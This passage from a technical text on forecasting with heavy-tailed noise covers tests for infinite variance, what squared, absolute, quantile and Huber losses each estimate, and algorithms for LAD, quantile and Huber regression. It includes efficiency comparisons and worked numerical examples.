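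### Formal tests for infinite variance

The sample variance is always finite, so a test has to look at how large it is relative to something else. Trapani (2016), in *Testing for (In)Finite Moments*, starts from the hypothesis that a chosen moment is infinite. For the variance, one version works like this:

1. Divide the mean squared residual by the square of the mean absolute residual, and rescale the ratio so that Gaussian data give about 1. Call the result M.
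2. Draw a large set of random numbers from a standard Gaussian and multiply each by √(e^M).
3. Count how many fall below 1, and how many fall below −1.

If the variance is infinite, M grows without limit as data accumulate. The multiplied numbers then spread out so far that the share below 1 and the share below −1 both approach a half. If M = 1, the shares are about 73% and 27%. The test rejects infinite variance when the shares are too far from a half.

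Because the random numbers are artificial, two people with the same data can reach different conclusions. More seriously, the test can hardly distinguish a very large finite variance from an infinite one. For the mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviations 1 and 100, M settles at about 25, and the share below 1 differs from a half by about one part in a million. Detecting that difference would take hundreds of billions of random draws. The test can also miss an infinite variance, because it relies on extreme values being present in the sample, as *Measuring productivity dispersion* (2019) notes. When the test uses regression residuals, Trapani also requires the inputs to have a finite variance, because extreme inputs can inflate the residuals even if the errors are well behaved. Heinrich and Winkler (2023) provide the test in the R package *finity*.

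Other tests have different weaknesses. Fedotenkov's 2013 test reverses the hypotheses by assuming that the moment is finite, then checks whether the full sample and a smaller subsample give similar estimates of it. According to *Subordinated Gaussian Random Fields* (2020), the test's accuracy deteriorates quickly for higher moments. *Modified Greenwood statistic and its application for statistical testing* (2024) tests for infinite variance within a chosen family, such as Student's t, so the result depends on choosing the right family. Within the stable family, the method can test only whether the noise is Gaussian.

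*Testing Finite Moment Conditions for the Consistency and the Root-N Asymptotic Normality* (2020) cites work by Müller showing that the usual t-tests can be badly off even when the variance is finite, if the third moment is not. A forecaster with a few thousand residuals and an estimate of α between about 1.5 and 4 might as well accept not knowing whether the variance is finite and choose a method that works either way.

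### What each loss estimates

Robust losses are not simply safer ways of computing the same forecast. As in the example of the seven numbers, squared loss leads to the mean of the possible outcomes and absolute loss to the median. Quantile loss leads to the τ-quantile, as Gneiting notes, and the reason is short. Let F(m) be the probability that the outcome is at or below the forecast m. Raising m by a small amount adds 1 − τ per unit to the loss if the outcome is below m and saves τ per unit if it is above. The two effects balance when

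(1 − τ)·F(m) = τ·(1 − F(m))

which simplifies to F(m) = τ. In a forecasting model, all of these are conditional on the past values and other inputs.

Taggart (2021), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, calls the target of Huber loss the Huber mean. It is the value m at which the errors, capped at δ and −δ, average zero. It approaches the median as δ shrinks and the mean, if there is one, as δ grows. It depends on the shape of the distribution only within δ of m. Further out, it depends only on how much probability lies on each side, which is useful when the far tail is hard to model.

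The mean, the median and the Huber mean are equal for symmetric outcomes but can differ greatly for skewed ones. For example, if Z is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 1.5, the lognormal variable e^Z has median e⁰ = 1 and mean e^(σ²/2) ≈ 3.08.

| Loss | Best forecast | Chance of a higher outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 1.00 | 50% |
| Huber, δ = 1 | 1.17 | 46% |
| Huber, δ = 5 | 1.97 | 33% |
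| Squared | 3.08 | 23% |
| Quantile, τ = 0.9 | 6.84 | 10% |

All moments of the lognormal are finite, so the differences come from skewness rather than infinite variance. A company with 1,000 products whose demand follows this distribution should expect total sales of about 3,080 units. If it switches from squared to absolute loss because its data contain outliers, its forecasts will add up to 1,000 units. Fitting the logarithm of sales by least squares and exponentiating the result has the same effect, because it also gives the median here.

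Gneiting's simulated series is another example. The quantity to forecast is Zₜ², which represents a volatile asset value. Its median is only 0.455 times its mean at any level of volatility.

The Huber mean usually lies between the median and the mean, but not always. Suppose the outcome is −1 with probability 0.4, 0 with probability 0.3 and 10 with probability 0.3. The median is 0 and the mean is 2.6, but with δ = 1 the Huber mean is about −0.14. The Huber loss caps the pull of the 10, so the more probable −1 outweighs it. Taggart shows that an asymmetric version of the Huber mean can fall outside the corresponding range even for a simple exponential distribution.

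### Choosing the target from the use of the forecast

Suppose a product sells nothing on 60% of days and ten units on the other 40%. Its median daily sales are zero, so a shop that stocks the median will never stock the product. The mean is four units, which is right for planning a month's supply but is never the sales on any day. Minimizing Huber loss with δ = 2 gives a forecast of 1.33 units, which is no use for daily stocking or monthly planning.

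The mean is the right forecast for totals and budgets, because the expected total is always the sum of the expected values. The median total can differ from the sum of the medians. If the product's sales on two successive days are independent, the total is 0 with probability 0.36, 10 with probability 0.48 and 20 with probability 0.16. The median total is therefore 10, although both daily medians are 0.

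If being too low and too high have different costs, the right target is a quantile, and the costs determine which one. Let each unit of unmet demand cost a and each unsold unit cost b. Adding one more unit to the stock saves a if demand turns out to be higher and wastes b if it doesn't. It is worth adding units until b·F(m) = a·(1 − F(m)), so the best stock level is the quantile with

τ = a / (a + b)

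If a lost sale costs £6 and an unsold unit spoils at a cost of £2, τ is 0.75. For the product that sells on 40% of days, the 0.75-quantile is ten units. Stocking ten has an expected cost of £12 a day, compared with £24 for stocking nothing. Equal costs would give the median, which is zero for this product, and stocking nothing is the cheapest policy if a is less than 1.5 times b. The formula assumes that costs are proportional to the size of the error and that unsold units don't carry over to the next day.

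Decisions that cover several days need more than a quantile for each day. If the two days' sales always matched instead of being independent, each day's distribution would stay the same, but the median total would be 0 instead of 10. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) proves that separate daily distributions cannot, in general, determine the probabilities of multi-day events. The forecaster needs either a model of the total or simulated paths that preserve the dependence between days. The paper also warns that a model trained on quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9 is unreliable at levels such as 0.99.

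Sometimes Huber loss itself describes the user's preferences. Taggart reports that the Australian Bureau of Meteorology had no policy on what its daily maximum temperature forecasts should estimate, so it chose a loss by considering how the public would react to errors. The bureau preferred five errors of 1°C to four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C, which rules out absolute loss. It also preferred errors of 9°C and 0°C to errors of 8°C and 4°C, which rules out squared loss. Huber loss with δ = 3 agrees with both preferences. Whatever the target, the score used to measure accuracy on test data has to match it.

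### When the variance is infinite or there is no mean

When α is between 1 and 2, the conditional mean still exists, but the variance is infinite, so every forecast has an infinite mean squared error. Minimizing that error is therefore no longer a reason to call the conditional mean the best predictor. Brockwell and Lindner, in *Prediction of Lévy-driven CARMA processes*, derive the conditional mean for continuous-time relatives of autoregressions whose noise has a finite mean.

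Comparing forecasts in pairs partly rescues squared loss. For two fixed forecasts a and b and an outcome y, the difference between the squared errors is

(y − a)² − (y − b)² = a² − b² − 2(a − b)y

Subtracting one forecast's squared error from another's cancels the y² terms, so the expected difference is finite and favours the forecast closer to the mean. Squared loss therefore still targets the mean, although averages of squared errors remain erratic.

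Cline and Brockwell (1985), in *Linear prediction of ARMA processes with infinite variance*, choose the linear forecast that minimises dispersion instead of mean squared error. The forecast error is a weighted sum of independent innovations, Σcⱼeⱼ, and its dispersion is Σ|cⱼ|^α, where α is the tail index of the innovations. For symmetric stable noise, minimising the dispersion also minimises the scale of the error. For other noise with power-law tails, the ratio of P(|forecast error| > x) to P(|innovation| > x) approaches the dispersion as x grows, so minimising the dispersion makes very large errors as rare as a linear forecast can make them.

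In the autoregression yₜ = φyₜ₋₁ + eₜ, forecasting the next value as a·yₙ has dispersion

1 + |φ − a|^α / (1 − |φ|^α)

The error dispersion is smallest at a = φ, so the best linear forecast has the same formula as with Gaussian noise. For φ = 0.5 and α = 1.5, always forecasting the long-run mean of zero gives errors with a dispersion of 1.55, so huge errors are about 55% more common than with the best forecast.

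The minimum-dispersion forecast and the conditional mean can differ if the recorded values contain noise. Chouity, Hannoun and colleagues (2026), in *On Linear Estimators for some Stable Vectors*, consider a stable quantity X observed as Y = X + Z, where Z is independent stable noise with the same α. Write s and r for the scales of X and Z. The conditional mean and the minimum-dispersion estimate both multiply Y by a weight:

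- Conditional mean: s^α / (s^α + r^α)
- Minimum dispersion, for α above 1: s^(α/(α−1)) / (s^(α/(α−1)) + r^(α/(α−1)))

With s = 2 and r = 1, both weights are 0.8 if the variables are Gaussian. If α = 1.5, the conditional mean is 0.74Y and the minimum-dispersion estimate is 0.89Y. Huge errors are about 7% rarer with the minimum-dispersion estimate. When α is 1 or less, its weight is 1 if X has the larger scale and 0 if Z does. Chouity and colleagues also examine variables that are heavy-tailed because the same random volatility multiplies both, and for these the two estimates are identical.

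The formula for the conditional mean holds even when α is 1 or less and X has no unconditional mean. Once Y is known, X can be very large only if Z is also very large and almost exactly cancels it, which is rare enough for the conditional mean to exist. This does not help with forecasting an autoregression, because the next innovation is independent of everything already observed, so if it has no mean, the next value has none either.

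Medians and other quantiles exist for any α, and so does the Huber mean, because its definition uses only capped errors. For symmetric stable noise, the median is the centre of the distribution whether or not the mean exists. Expected absolute loss is infinite when α is 1 or less, but the difference between two forecasts' absolute errors never exceeds the distance between the forecasts, so forecasts can still be compared in pairs.

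Budgeting is harder because there is no finite expected total to forecast. The typical total of n independent positive costs with α = 0.8 grows like n^1.25, so doubling the number of items multiplies the total by about 2.4, and no fixed allowance per item is enough. The total still has quantiles, and the expected cost is finite if costs are capped at a fixed limit, such as the maximum payout under an insurance policy.

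## Fitting with absolute and quantile loss

A forecaster who wants the median or another quantile can fit it directly by minimising absolute or quantile loss. There is no formula for the coefficients, because the slope of these losses jumps at zero, but standard software finds the exact minimum quickly for most forecasting problems. The estimates are less precise than those from least squares when the noise is close to normal, and some quantiles remain hard to estimate even with a lot of data.

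### The linear programme

A linear programme minimises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear equations and inequalities. To turn quantile fitting into one, split each residual into a positive part u and a negative part v. A residual of 5 has u = 5 and v = 0, and a residual of −3 has u = 0 and v = 3. Write xᵢ for the inputs of observation i, including a 1 for the constant, and β for the coefficients. The problem is to choose β and all the uᵢ and vᵢ so as to

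minimise Σ(τuᵢ + (1 − τ)vᵢ)

subject to yᵢ − xᵢ·β = uᵢ − vᵢ, uᵢ ≥ 0 and vᵢ ≥ 0

The constraints also allow u = 7 and v = 2 for a residual of 5, but lowering both by 2 reduces the loss, so the minimum never contains such a pair. Setting τ = ½ gives LAD. Koenker recounts that Francis Edgeworth had an effective algorithm for LAD in 1888, but the method was neglected until the 1950s, when researchers recognised LAD fitting as a linear programme.

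A linear programme always has a solution at a corner of the region allowed by the constraints. Here a corner is a fit that passes exactly through as many observations as there are coefficients, so a LAD line with a slope and a constant goes through two data points. The simplex method moves from corner to corner, lowering the loss. SAS's *The QUANTREG Procedure* describes this method as suitable for fewer than 5,000 observations and 50 variables. Interior-point methods instead move through the inside of the region, with a penalty that keeps them away from its edges until they are close to the solution.

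According to *Fast algorithms for the quantile regression process* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Melly, 2019), the computation for n observations and k coefficients grows like n² for the simplex method and like n·k³·(ln n)² for interior-point methods. The factor k³ matters when there are many inputs. *A Pathwise Coordinate Descent Algorithm for LASSO Penalized Quantile Regression* (2025) reports that interior-point methods become very slow or run out of memory once the number of inputs approaches the number of observations.

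Portnoy and Koenker (1997), in *The Gaussian Hare and the Laplacian Tortoise*, save time by first fitting a subsample. That fit shows which observations almost certainly lie above or below the final line. The algorithm merges each group into one artificial observation, solves the much smaller problem and checks that the guesses were right. Chernozhukov and colleagues extend the idea to many quantiles by using the fit at one level to guess the signs of the residuals at the next. With their algorithms, a laptop took about 30 minutes to fit 91 quantiles to 2.2 million observations and repeat the fits on 100 resampled data sets. Chernozhukov and colleagues estimate that Stata's built-in commands would have taken over two months.

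### Reweighted least squares

Another method needs only a least-squares routine. Since |r| = r²/|r|, the sum of absolute residuals is also a weighted sum of squares, with weights 1/|r|. The weights depend on residuals that are not yet known, so the method alternates between the two:

1. Fit by ordinary least squares.
2. Give each observation the weight 1/(|r| + c), where r is its current residual and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero.
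3. Refit by weighted least squares, and return to step 2 until the coefficients stop changing.

For other quantiles, multiply the weight by τ if the residual is positive and by 1 − τ if it is negative.

*Median regression with differential privacy* (2020) uses c = 0.05. With this value, the forecast for the seven numbers 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12 and 100 starts at the mean, 22.9, moves to 12.5, 11.2, 10.8 and 10.7, and eventually settles at 10.05. This is slightly above the median, 10, because c rounds off the corner of the absolute loss.

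*Fast Algorithms for ℓp-Regression* (2022) reports that researchers have studied iteratively reweighted least squares for about 60 years without bounding the number of steps it needs from an arbitrary start. *Improved Convergence for ℓ∞ and ℓ1 Regression via Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares* (Ene and Vladu, 2019) proves a bound for a modified version. For a fixed relative accuracy, this bound grows roughly like the cube root of the number of observations.

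Another option is to smooth the loss itself. *Smoothed Quantile Regression with Large-Scale Inference* (2020) averages the quantile loss over a small window around each error, which makes it differentiable and keeps it convex, so any local minimum is a global one. With τ = ½ and equal weights within the window, the result is the Huber loss, apart from constants. *Composite Lp-quantile regression, near quantile regression and the oracle model selection theory* (2025) develops another smooth version and shows that its estimates have the same large-sample distribution as ordinary quantile estimates.

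### Why the size of an error hardly matters

At the minimum, the observations' pulls on each coefficient cancel, so Σψ(eᵢ)xᵢ = 0. Under quantile loss, ψ depends only on the sign of the error, so an error of a million has the same pull as an error of 1 with the same inputs. Chernozhukov and colleagues point out that an observation off the line can move any distance up or down without changing the coefficients, as long as it stays on the same side of the line.

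Suppose a series takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 100 at times 0 to 4. The least absolute deviations (LAD) line has a slope of 1 and passes through the first four points. The least-squares line has a slope of 20.2. At time 5, LAD forecasts 5 and least squares forecasts 81.8. If the 100 becomes 1,000, the least-squares slope rises to 200.2 and the LAD line does not change.

Absolute and quantile losses limit each outlier's influence on the fit, but the influence of many outliers on the same side can add up. If a random 10% of Gaussian errors become huge and positive, the median moves to what was the 55.6th percentile, 0.14 standard deviations too high. An adversary who could see the data would do more damage by moving the lowest 10% of errors to the top. This would move the median to the old 60th percentile, 0.25 standard deviations too high, and more data would not reduce the shift.

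*Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) studies this kind of adversary in regression and finds that the error of median regression goes to zero only if the corrupted share does. When there is a single input and the adversary cannot change it, using only observations with large input values works better. A given shift in the response changes the slope less at these observations, because the slope is the response divided by the input. With a suitable cutoff for the input, this estimator achieves the best possible rate.

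### What LAD costs

Ignoring the size of the errors wastes information when the noise is well behaved. To see how much, let q be the true τ-quantile of n independent errors, and let f(q) be their density at that point. The share of the sample below q varies around τ with variance τ(1 − τ)/n, as in n tosses of a biased coin. Near q, moving the forecast by a small amount d changes the share below it by about f(q)·d. A discrepancy of s in the share therefore moves the sample quantile by about s/f(q), which gives it a variance of

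τ(1 − τ) / (n·f(q)²)

When a regression's errors are independent of its inputs, the variance of the quantile-regression slopes follows the usual least-squares formula, with τ(1 − τ)/f(q)² in place of the error variance σ². If f(q), the density at the quantile, varies with the inputs, a more general formula is needed. *Smoothing quantile regressions* (2019) gives one that weights the inputs by the density at each observation's own quantile.

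For the median, τ(1 − τ)/f(q)² is 1/(4f(0)²) when the errors have median zero. The efficiency of LAD relative to least squares is therefore

4·f(0)²·σ²

With Gaussian noise, f(0) = 1/(σ√(2π)), and the efficiency is 2/π, or about 0.64.

| Noise | Efficiency of LAD | LAD observations that match 100 for least squares |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.64 | 157 |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | 0.96 | 104 |
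| Student's t, 4 degrees of freedom | 1.125 | 89 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1.62 | 62 |
| Laplace | 2 | 50 |

With the same amount of Gaussian data, the typical LAD error is about 25% larger than the least-squares error. In *Example of efficiency for mean vs. median*, Cook (2009) puts the break-even point for Student's t noise at 4.68 degrees of freedom, below which LAD is more accurate. The degrees of freedom equal the tail index, so LAD can be the better choice at tail indices well above 2, where the variance is still finite.

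The tail index alone does not determine whether LAD is more efficient than least squares. Laplace noise has tails that fall exponentially, faster than any power, but LAD is still twice as efficient because the density has a sharp peak at the median. LAD does well when σ is large relative to the width of the central peak, whether or not the tails are heavy.

Occasional moderate outliers make less difference than one might expect. Suppose a share ε of the errors comes from a Gaussian three times as wide as the rest, an example that John Tukey made famous in 1960. The variance rises from 1 to 1 + 8ε, and the density at the median falls by a factor of 1 − 2ε/3. The efficiency of LAD becomes

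(2/π)·(1 − 2ε/3)²·(1 + 8ε)

This ratio is 0.68 with 1% contamination and 0.83 with 5%, and LAD matches least squares at about 10%. The ratio peaks at 1.44, when about 42% of the errors come from the wider distribution. Estimates of spread are much more sensitive to contamination. Gerstenberger and Vogel (2014), in *On the Efficiency of Gini's Mean Difference*, recall Tukey's finding that the mean absolute deviation becomes more efficient than the standard deviation with less than 1% contamination. LAD also needs less contamination to beat least squares when the outliers are much wider, as in the earlier mixture of two Gaussians.

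### Rank-based estimates under stable noise

If the noise is stable with α below 2, least squares has infinite variance, so the efficiency ratio is no longer informative. Hallin, Swan and colleagues (2013), in *One-step R-estimation in linear models with stable errors*, therefore use LAD as the benchmark. With well-behaved inputs, rank-based estimates converge at the same √n rate as LAD for every α and can be much more precise.

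A rank-based estimate uses more than the sign of each residual but ignores its exact size. Hallin and colleagues start from the LAD fit, rank the residuals and give each one a pull that depends only on its rank. In the Wilcoxon version, the pulls rise in equal steps from the most negative residual to the most positive. They then improve the slopes by taking one step in the direction of the combined pull. The largest residual has the same rank whether it is 100 or 1,000, which limits its influence. The method can't estimate the constant, because adding the same amount to every residual leaves the ranks unchanged. A forecaster can use the median of the final residuals as the constant.

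Hallin and colleagues simulated 1,000 samples of 100 observations with two inputs. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimates of one slope, whose true value is 1. The estimates in the last column use pulls designed for symmetric stable noise with α = 1.2.

| Noise | Least squares | LAD | Ranks, Wilcoxon | Ranks, for α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 2 (Gaussian) | 0.068 | 0.107 | 0.072 | 0.116 |
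| α = 1.8 | 0.195 | 0.104 | 0.075 | 0.098 |
| α = 1.2 | 124 | 0.116 | 0.121 | 0.096 |
| α = 0.5, skewed | 5.4 × 10¹⁴ | 0.232 | 0.298 | 0.175 |

In the Gaussian row, the ratio 0.068/0.107 is 0.64, which agrees well with the theory. The least-squares figures for α below 2 are unreliable because they are averages of a quantity with an infinite expected value. In a second simulation with four inputs, the least-squares figure for α = 1.2 was 15,819 instead of 124, while the LAD figure was 0.085.

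Wilcoxon ranks are a good choice when α is near 2. They are almost as accurate as least squares under Gaussian noise, and at α = 1.8 LAD needs about 39% more data to match them in large samples. But at α = 1.2, LAD was slightly better in the simulation. Hallin and colleagues find that pulls designed for α = 1.4 beat LAD in large samples for every α between 1 and 2. However, an estimate using pulls designed for skewed noise with α = 0.5 needs about nine times as much data as LAD if the noise is actually symmetric with α = 1.8.

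These comparisons all cover regressions with well-behaved inputs. The efficiencies do not apply to a stationary autoregression with infinite-variance innovations, because LAD converges faster than √n there.

### Low density and extreme levels

The variance formula has f(q)² in its denominator, so a quantile is hard to estimate if few observations fall near it. Suppose a shop sells about 20 units on ordinary days and about 100 on market days, and the two are equally common. Sales are rarely near 60. The sample median will be close to 20 if the record contains slightly more ordinary days and close to 100 if it contains slightly more market days. The mean stays near 60 either way. Adding the type of day as an input solves this problem, because sales on each type of day cluster around a single value.

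Density is also low in the tails. In the seven-number example, the best forecast jumps from 12 to 100 as τ passes 6/7, which is why the 0.9-quantile rose to 1,000 when the outlier did. A longer record puts more observations beyond the 0.9-quantile, so the estimate no longer depends on a single value, but heavy tails still make this quantile much harder to estimate than the median. The table shows τ(1 − τ)/f(q)², the variance before division by n, for standard Gaussian and standard Cauchy noise.

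| Level τ | Gaussian | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 97 |
| 0.99 | 13.9 | 100,000 |

The Cauchy quantiles themselves are larger too, so the error relative to the quantile is a fairer measure. For a power-law tail, the density at a high quantile q is approximately α(1 − τ)/q. Putting this into the variance formula gives a relative standard error of

1 / (α√m)

where m = n(1 − τ) is the expected number of observations beyond the quantile. With α = 1.5 and 10,000 observations, about 100 lie beyond the 0.99-quantile, and the standard error is about 7% of its value. With 1,000 observations, it is about 21%.

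This approximation needs enough observations in the tail, and a regression needs more of them than an estimate of a single quantile does. Chernozhukov and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the usual normal approximation works for quantile levels between 15k/n and 1 − 15k/n, where k is the number of coefficients and n is the number of observations. With five coefficients, 1,000 observations give a range of 0.075 to 0.925, and reaching 0.99 would take 7,500. More extreme levels require a model of the tail as well as a quantile fit.

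### Quantile autoregression

An ordinary autoregression assumes that past values shift the distribution of the next value without changing its shape. Koenker and Xiao (2006), in *Quantile autoregression*, drop this assumption by allowing different coefficients at each level:

Q(τ) = θ₀(τ) + θ₁(τ)yₜ₋₁ + … + θₚ(τ)yₜ₋ₚ

Here Q(τ) is the τ-quantile of yₜ given the past, and quantile loss estimates the coefficients separately for each τ. One can simulate the series by drawing a random number U between 0 and 1 at each step and using the coefficients for τ = U. U then determines both the size of the shock and how strongly the series depends on its past.

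In one of Koenker and Xiao's examples, the lag coefficient is 0.85 + 0.25τ. It exceeds 1 when τ is above 0.6, so on 40% of steps the series tends to move further from zero. The series is still stationary because the average squared coefficient is about 0.956, below 1.

Koenker and Xiao fitted the model to 699 weeks of US petrol prices from 1990 to 2004. The sum of the lag coefficients, which measures persistence, rose steadily from 0.948 at τ = 0.1 to 0.996 at the median and 1.047 at τ = 0.9. If last week's price was 10 cents higher and recent price changes were the same, the 0.1-quantile of this week's price was about 9.5 cents higher and the 0.9-quantile about 10.5 cents higher. High prices therefore came with more uncertainty, especially about further increases. A formal test rejected the hypothesis that the coefficients were the same at every quantile level.

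The pattern was different for annual US unemployment, where persistence was 0.74 at τ = 0.1, 0.93 at τ = 0.3 and only 0.60 at τ = 0.9. Least squares gave a single estimate of 0.72.

The theory behind these estimates and tests assumes innovations with finite variance. Heavy-tailed noise that meets this condition can make the tests more powerful. In simulations with 100 observations, the recommended version of the test detected one kind of varying coefficient 44% of the time under Student's t noise with three degrees of freedom and 39% of the time under Gaussian noise.

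### Crossing quantiles

Quantile lines with different slopes must cross somewhere. Suppose the 0.1-quantile of the next value is −1 + 0.95y and the 0.9-quantile is 1 + 1.05y, where y is the latest value. The lines cross at y = −20. At y = −30, the 0.1-quantile forecast is −29.5 and the 0.9-quantile forecast is −30.5, although the 0.9-quantile should never be the lower of the two.

In an ordinary regression, the inputs may never get near the point where the fitted quantile lines cross, but Koenker warns that the lines of a linear quantile autoregression whose slopes vary with τ always cross somewhere in the range of the series. He and Xiao therefore treat the model as a local approximation. The fitted quantiles are always in the right order at the average of the inputs, but a heavy-tailed series often moves far from its average. When Koenker and Xiao modelled US short-term interest rates,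 the lines crossed at low rates, and adding a curved term stopped the crossing.

A simpler remedy is to sort the forecasts for each date, which never increases the quantile loss summed over the levels. The loss for an outcome y and a forecast q at level τ is τ(y − q) + max(q − y, 0). Sorting leaves the sum of the second terms unchanged and lowers the sum of the first terms by pairing larger forecasts with larger values of τ. In the example above, sorting gives −30.5 and −29.5, which are in the right order but probably too close together. Frequent crossings are a sign that the model needs curvature or different inputs.

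### LAD when the inputs are heavy-tailed too

A bounded ψ does not limit the influence of extreme inputs, and an autoregression with heavy-tailed errors has heavy-tailed inputs too. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Estimation for High-Dimensional Time Series with Heavy Tails*, argue that LAD needs truncation in this situation. They replace the absolute error |e| with

ln(1 + λ|e| + (λ|e|)^α/α) / λ

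Here α is the order of a finite moment of the data, between 1 and 2, and λ determines where the truncation takes effect. The penalty for small errors is about the same as under absolute loss, but the penalty for large errors grows only logarithmically, so their influence on the fit falls towards zero as they grow. With λ = 0.035 and α = 1.2, an error of 1,000 has only about 3% as much influence as a very small error. However, the loss is no longer convex, so an algorithm can get stuck in a local minimum.

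Wang and colleagues prove that the expected absolute error of the truncated fit approaches its minimum at least as fast as 1/n^(1−1/α), ignoring logarithmic factors. They also simulate five series, each depending on its own previous value, with skewed power-law noise. The table gives the average absolute error of each fit. The ranges cover four choices of α in the truncated loss.

| Tail index of the noise | Plain LAD | Huber | Truncated LAD |
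|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 908 | 481 | 27–35 |
| 1.5 | 36 | 21 | 8.4–9.0 |
| 1.8 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 4.3 |

These differences probably have more to do with the fitting algorithm than with LAD itself. Wang and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the coefficients after each observation. They took 800 steps with a constant learning rate of 0.01, starting from coefficients of 2 when the true ones were between −0.4 and 0.6. Each LAD step is proportional to the input, so an input of 10,000 can change the coefficients by 100. Under the truncated loss, an extreme input combined with wrong coefficients produces an extreme error, which gets very little weight, so the step stays moderate. Fitting each series by linear programming gives the exact LAD estimate without these steps. For stationary autoregressions, that estimate also converges at the fast n^(1/α) rate from the earlier theory.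 The simulations are therefore good evidence for truncation in gradient-based training but weak evidence against exact LAD.

Wang and colleagues support their case with a one-dimensional example in which a share 1/√n of the values are exactly 0, the true median, and the rest lie below −1 or above 1, with power-law tails. They prove that in all large samples, the sample median misses by at least 1 at least 7.6% of the time, and a normal approximation puts the probability at about 32%. But these misses are caused by the low density near the median. Moving all the outlying values to exactly −1 or 1 would remove the heavy tails, and the sample median would still miss just as often. Such a miss also raises the expected absolute error by only about 1/√n, because the expected loss is almost flat between −1 and 1.

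*Out-of-Distribution generalization of quantile regression with heavy tailed inputs* (2026) develops theory for a separate difficulty, forecasting from inputs more extreme than most of the training data. In one of its examples, the predictable part of the response must depend only on the direction of the inputs, not their size, once they are extreme. A linear autoregression does not meet this condition, because its forecast keeps growing with the latest value.

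Tajdini, Scarlett and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Linear Regression Without a Variance*, use LAD only as a starting point. Their target is the conditional mean, and they allow the errors to be skewed in ways that depend on the inputs, so LAD alone could converge to the wrong slopes. Their method has three stages:

1. Fit LAD to separate blocks of data and keep the fit with the smallest median loss on other blocks.
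2. Compute residuals on fresh data and set the largest ones to zero, with a cutoff estimated from the data.
3. Regress these residuals on the inputs, using a method designed for finite variance, and add the result to the coefficients. Repeat the last two stages with new data.

With k coefficients, the error shrinks like (k/n)^(1−1/α) for a fixed confidence level, and Tajdini and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate under their assumptions. The method can be used without knowing α. As with other estimates of the mean, the rate is slower than LAD's √n. The theory requires independent observations and inputs with a finite fourth moment, so it does not cover autoregressions with infinite variance. The procedure as written also needs a lot of data, because its first stage alone requires 1,534 separate LAD fits at 95% confidence.

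## Fitting with Huber loss and setting its threshold

LAD is inefficient under Gaussian noise because it ignores the size of every error. Huber loss uses the sizes of errors up to a chosen threshold δ and caps the influence of larger ones. The traditional approach sets δ at a fixed multiple of the errors' typical size, while a newer one lets δ grow with the sample size. With skewed errors, the two approaches can give very different forecasts.

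### Huber's argument

In 1964 Huber asked which loss is best when most errors are Gaussian but a small share g come from an unknown source. Suppose an error is standard Gaussian with probability 1 − g and otherwise comes from some symmetric distribution H. In large samples, the estimated centre has variance V/n, where

V = E[ψ(e)²] / (E[ψ′(e)])²

As Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, points out, squared loss gives V = (1 − g) + g·(variance of H), which has no upper limit. Under Huber loss with threshold k, an error from H adds at most k² to the average in the numerator. The worst H puts all its errors beyond ±k, so that

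V = ((1 − g)·E[min(Z², k²)] + g·k²) / ((1 − g)·P(|Z| ≤ k))²

where Z is standard Gaussian. The k that minimises this worst case satisfies

2φ(k)/k − 2(1 − Φ(k)) = g/(1 − g)

with φ for the Gaussian density and Φ for the probability of a value below k. For g = 5%, the solution is k = 1.40 and the worst-case V is 1.26, compared with 1.74 for LAD.

Huber also proved that no other ψ has a smaller worst case. The proof uses an error distribution that is Gaussian in the middle and has exponential tails beyond ±k. The Huber estimate is the maximum likelihood estimate for this distribution, so no other ψ gives a smaller V for it, and the Huber estimate's V is no larger for any other H. Exponential tails are much lighter than power-law tails. The hardest errors to deal with are moderately large ones, because they could easily be Gaussian.

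The argument depends on H being symmetric. If 5% of the errors are huge and all positive, they shift the Huber estimate with k = 1.345 by about 0.086 standard deviations, and the median by 0.066. With more than about 170 observations, the Huber estimate's bias exceeds its standard error. *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location* (Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar, 2001) allows asymmetric contamination and chooses the loss by minimising a combination of variance and bias.

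### Fitting by reweighted least squares

The reweighting method for LAD also works for Huber loss. It usually starts from a robust fit, such as LAD, and gives each observation a weight of min(1, δ/|r|), where r is the observation's current residual.

Each weight times its residual equals ψ(r), so once the fit stops changing, it satisfies the Huber equations. No weight exceeds 1, so the weights stay finite even when a residual is zero. The loss is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum.

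For the seven numbers 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12 and 100 with δ = 2, start at the median, 10. The residuals are −2, −1, 0, 0, 1, 2 and 90. The first six observations get weight 1 and the last gets 2/90 ≈ 0.022. The new forecast is

(60 + 0.022 × 100) / (6 + 0.022) ≈ 10.33

The 8 is now 2.33 away, so its weight falls to 0.86. The next two passes give 10.39 and 10.399, close to the exact answer of 10.4.

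### The threshold in units of scale

A threshold of 2 is large for errors of about 0.1 and tiny for errors of about 1,000. The usual practice is therefore to set δ = k·s, where s estimates the standard deviation of the ordinary errors. The efficiency relative to least squares under Gaussian noise is 1/V with g = 0:

(2Φ(k) − 1)² / (2Φ(k) − 1 − 2kφ(k) + 2k²(1 − Φ(k)))

| k | Gaussian efficiency | Contamination for which k is best | Worst-case V with 5% contamination |
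|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (LAD) | 64% | near 100% | 1.74 |
| 0.5 | 79% | 44% | 1.42 |
| 1 | 90% | 14% | 1.28 |
| 1.345 | 95% | 5.8% | 1.26 |
| 1.5 | 96% | 3.8% | 1.26 |
| 2 | 99% | 0.8% | 1.31 |
| Infinite (least squares) | 100% | 0% | no limit |

The popular value k = 1.345 comes from requiring 95% efficiency. *Bayesian X-Learner* (2026) gives it as the best choice for 5% contamination. The equation gives 1.40 for that level, but any value between 1 and 2 works about equally well there.

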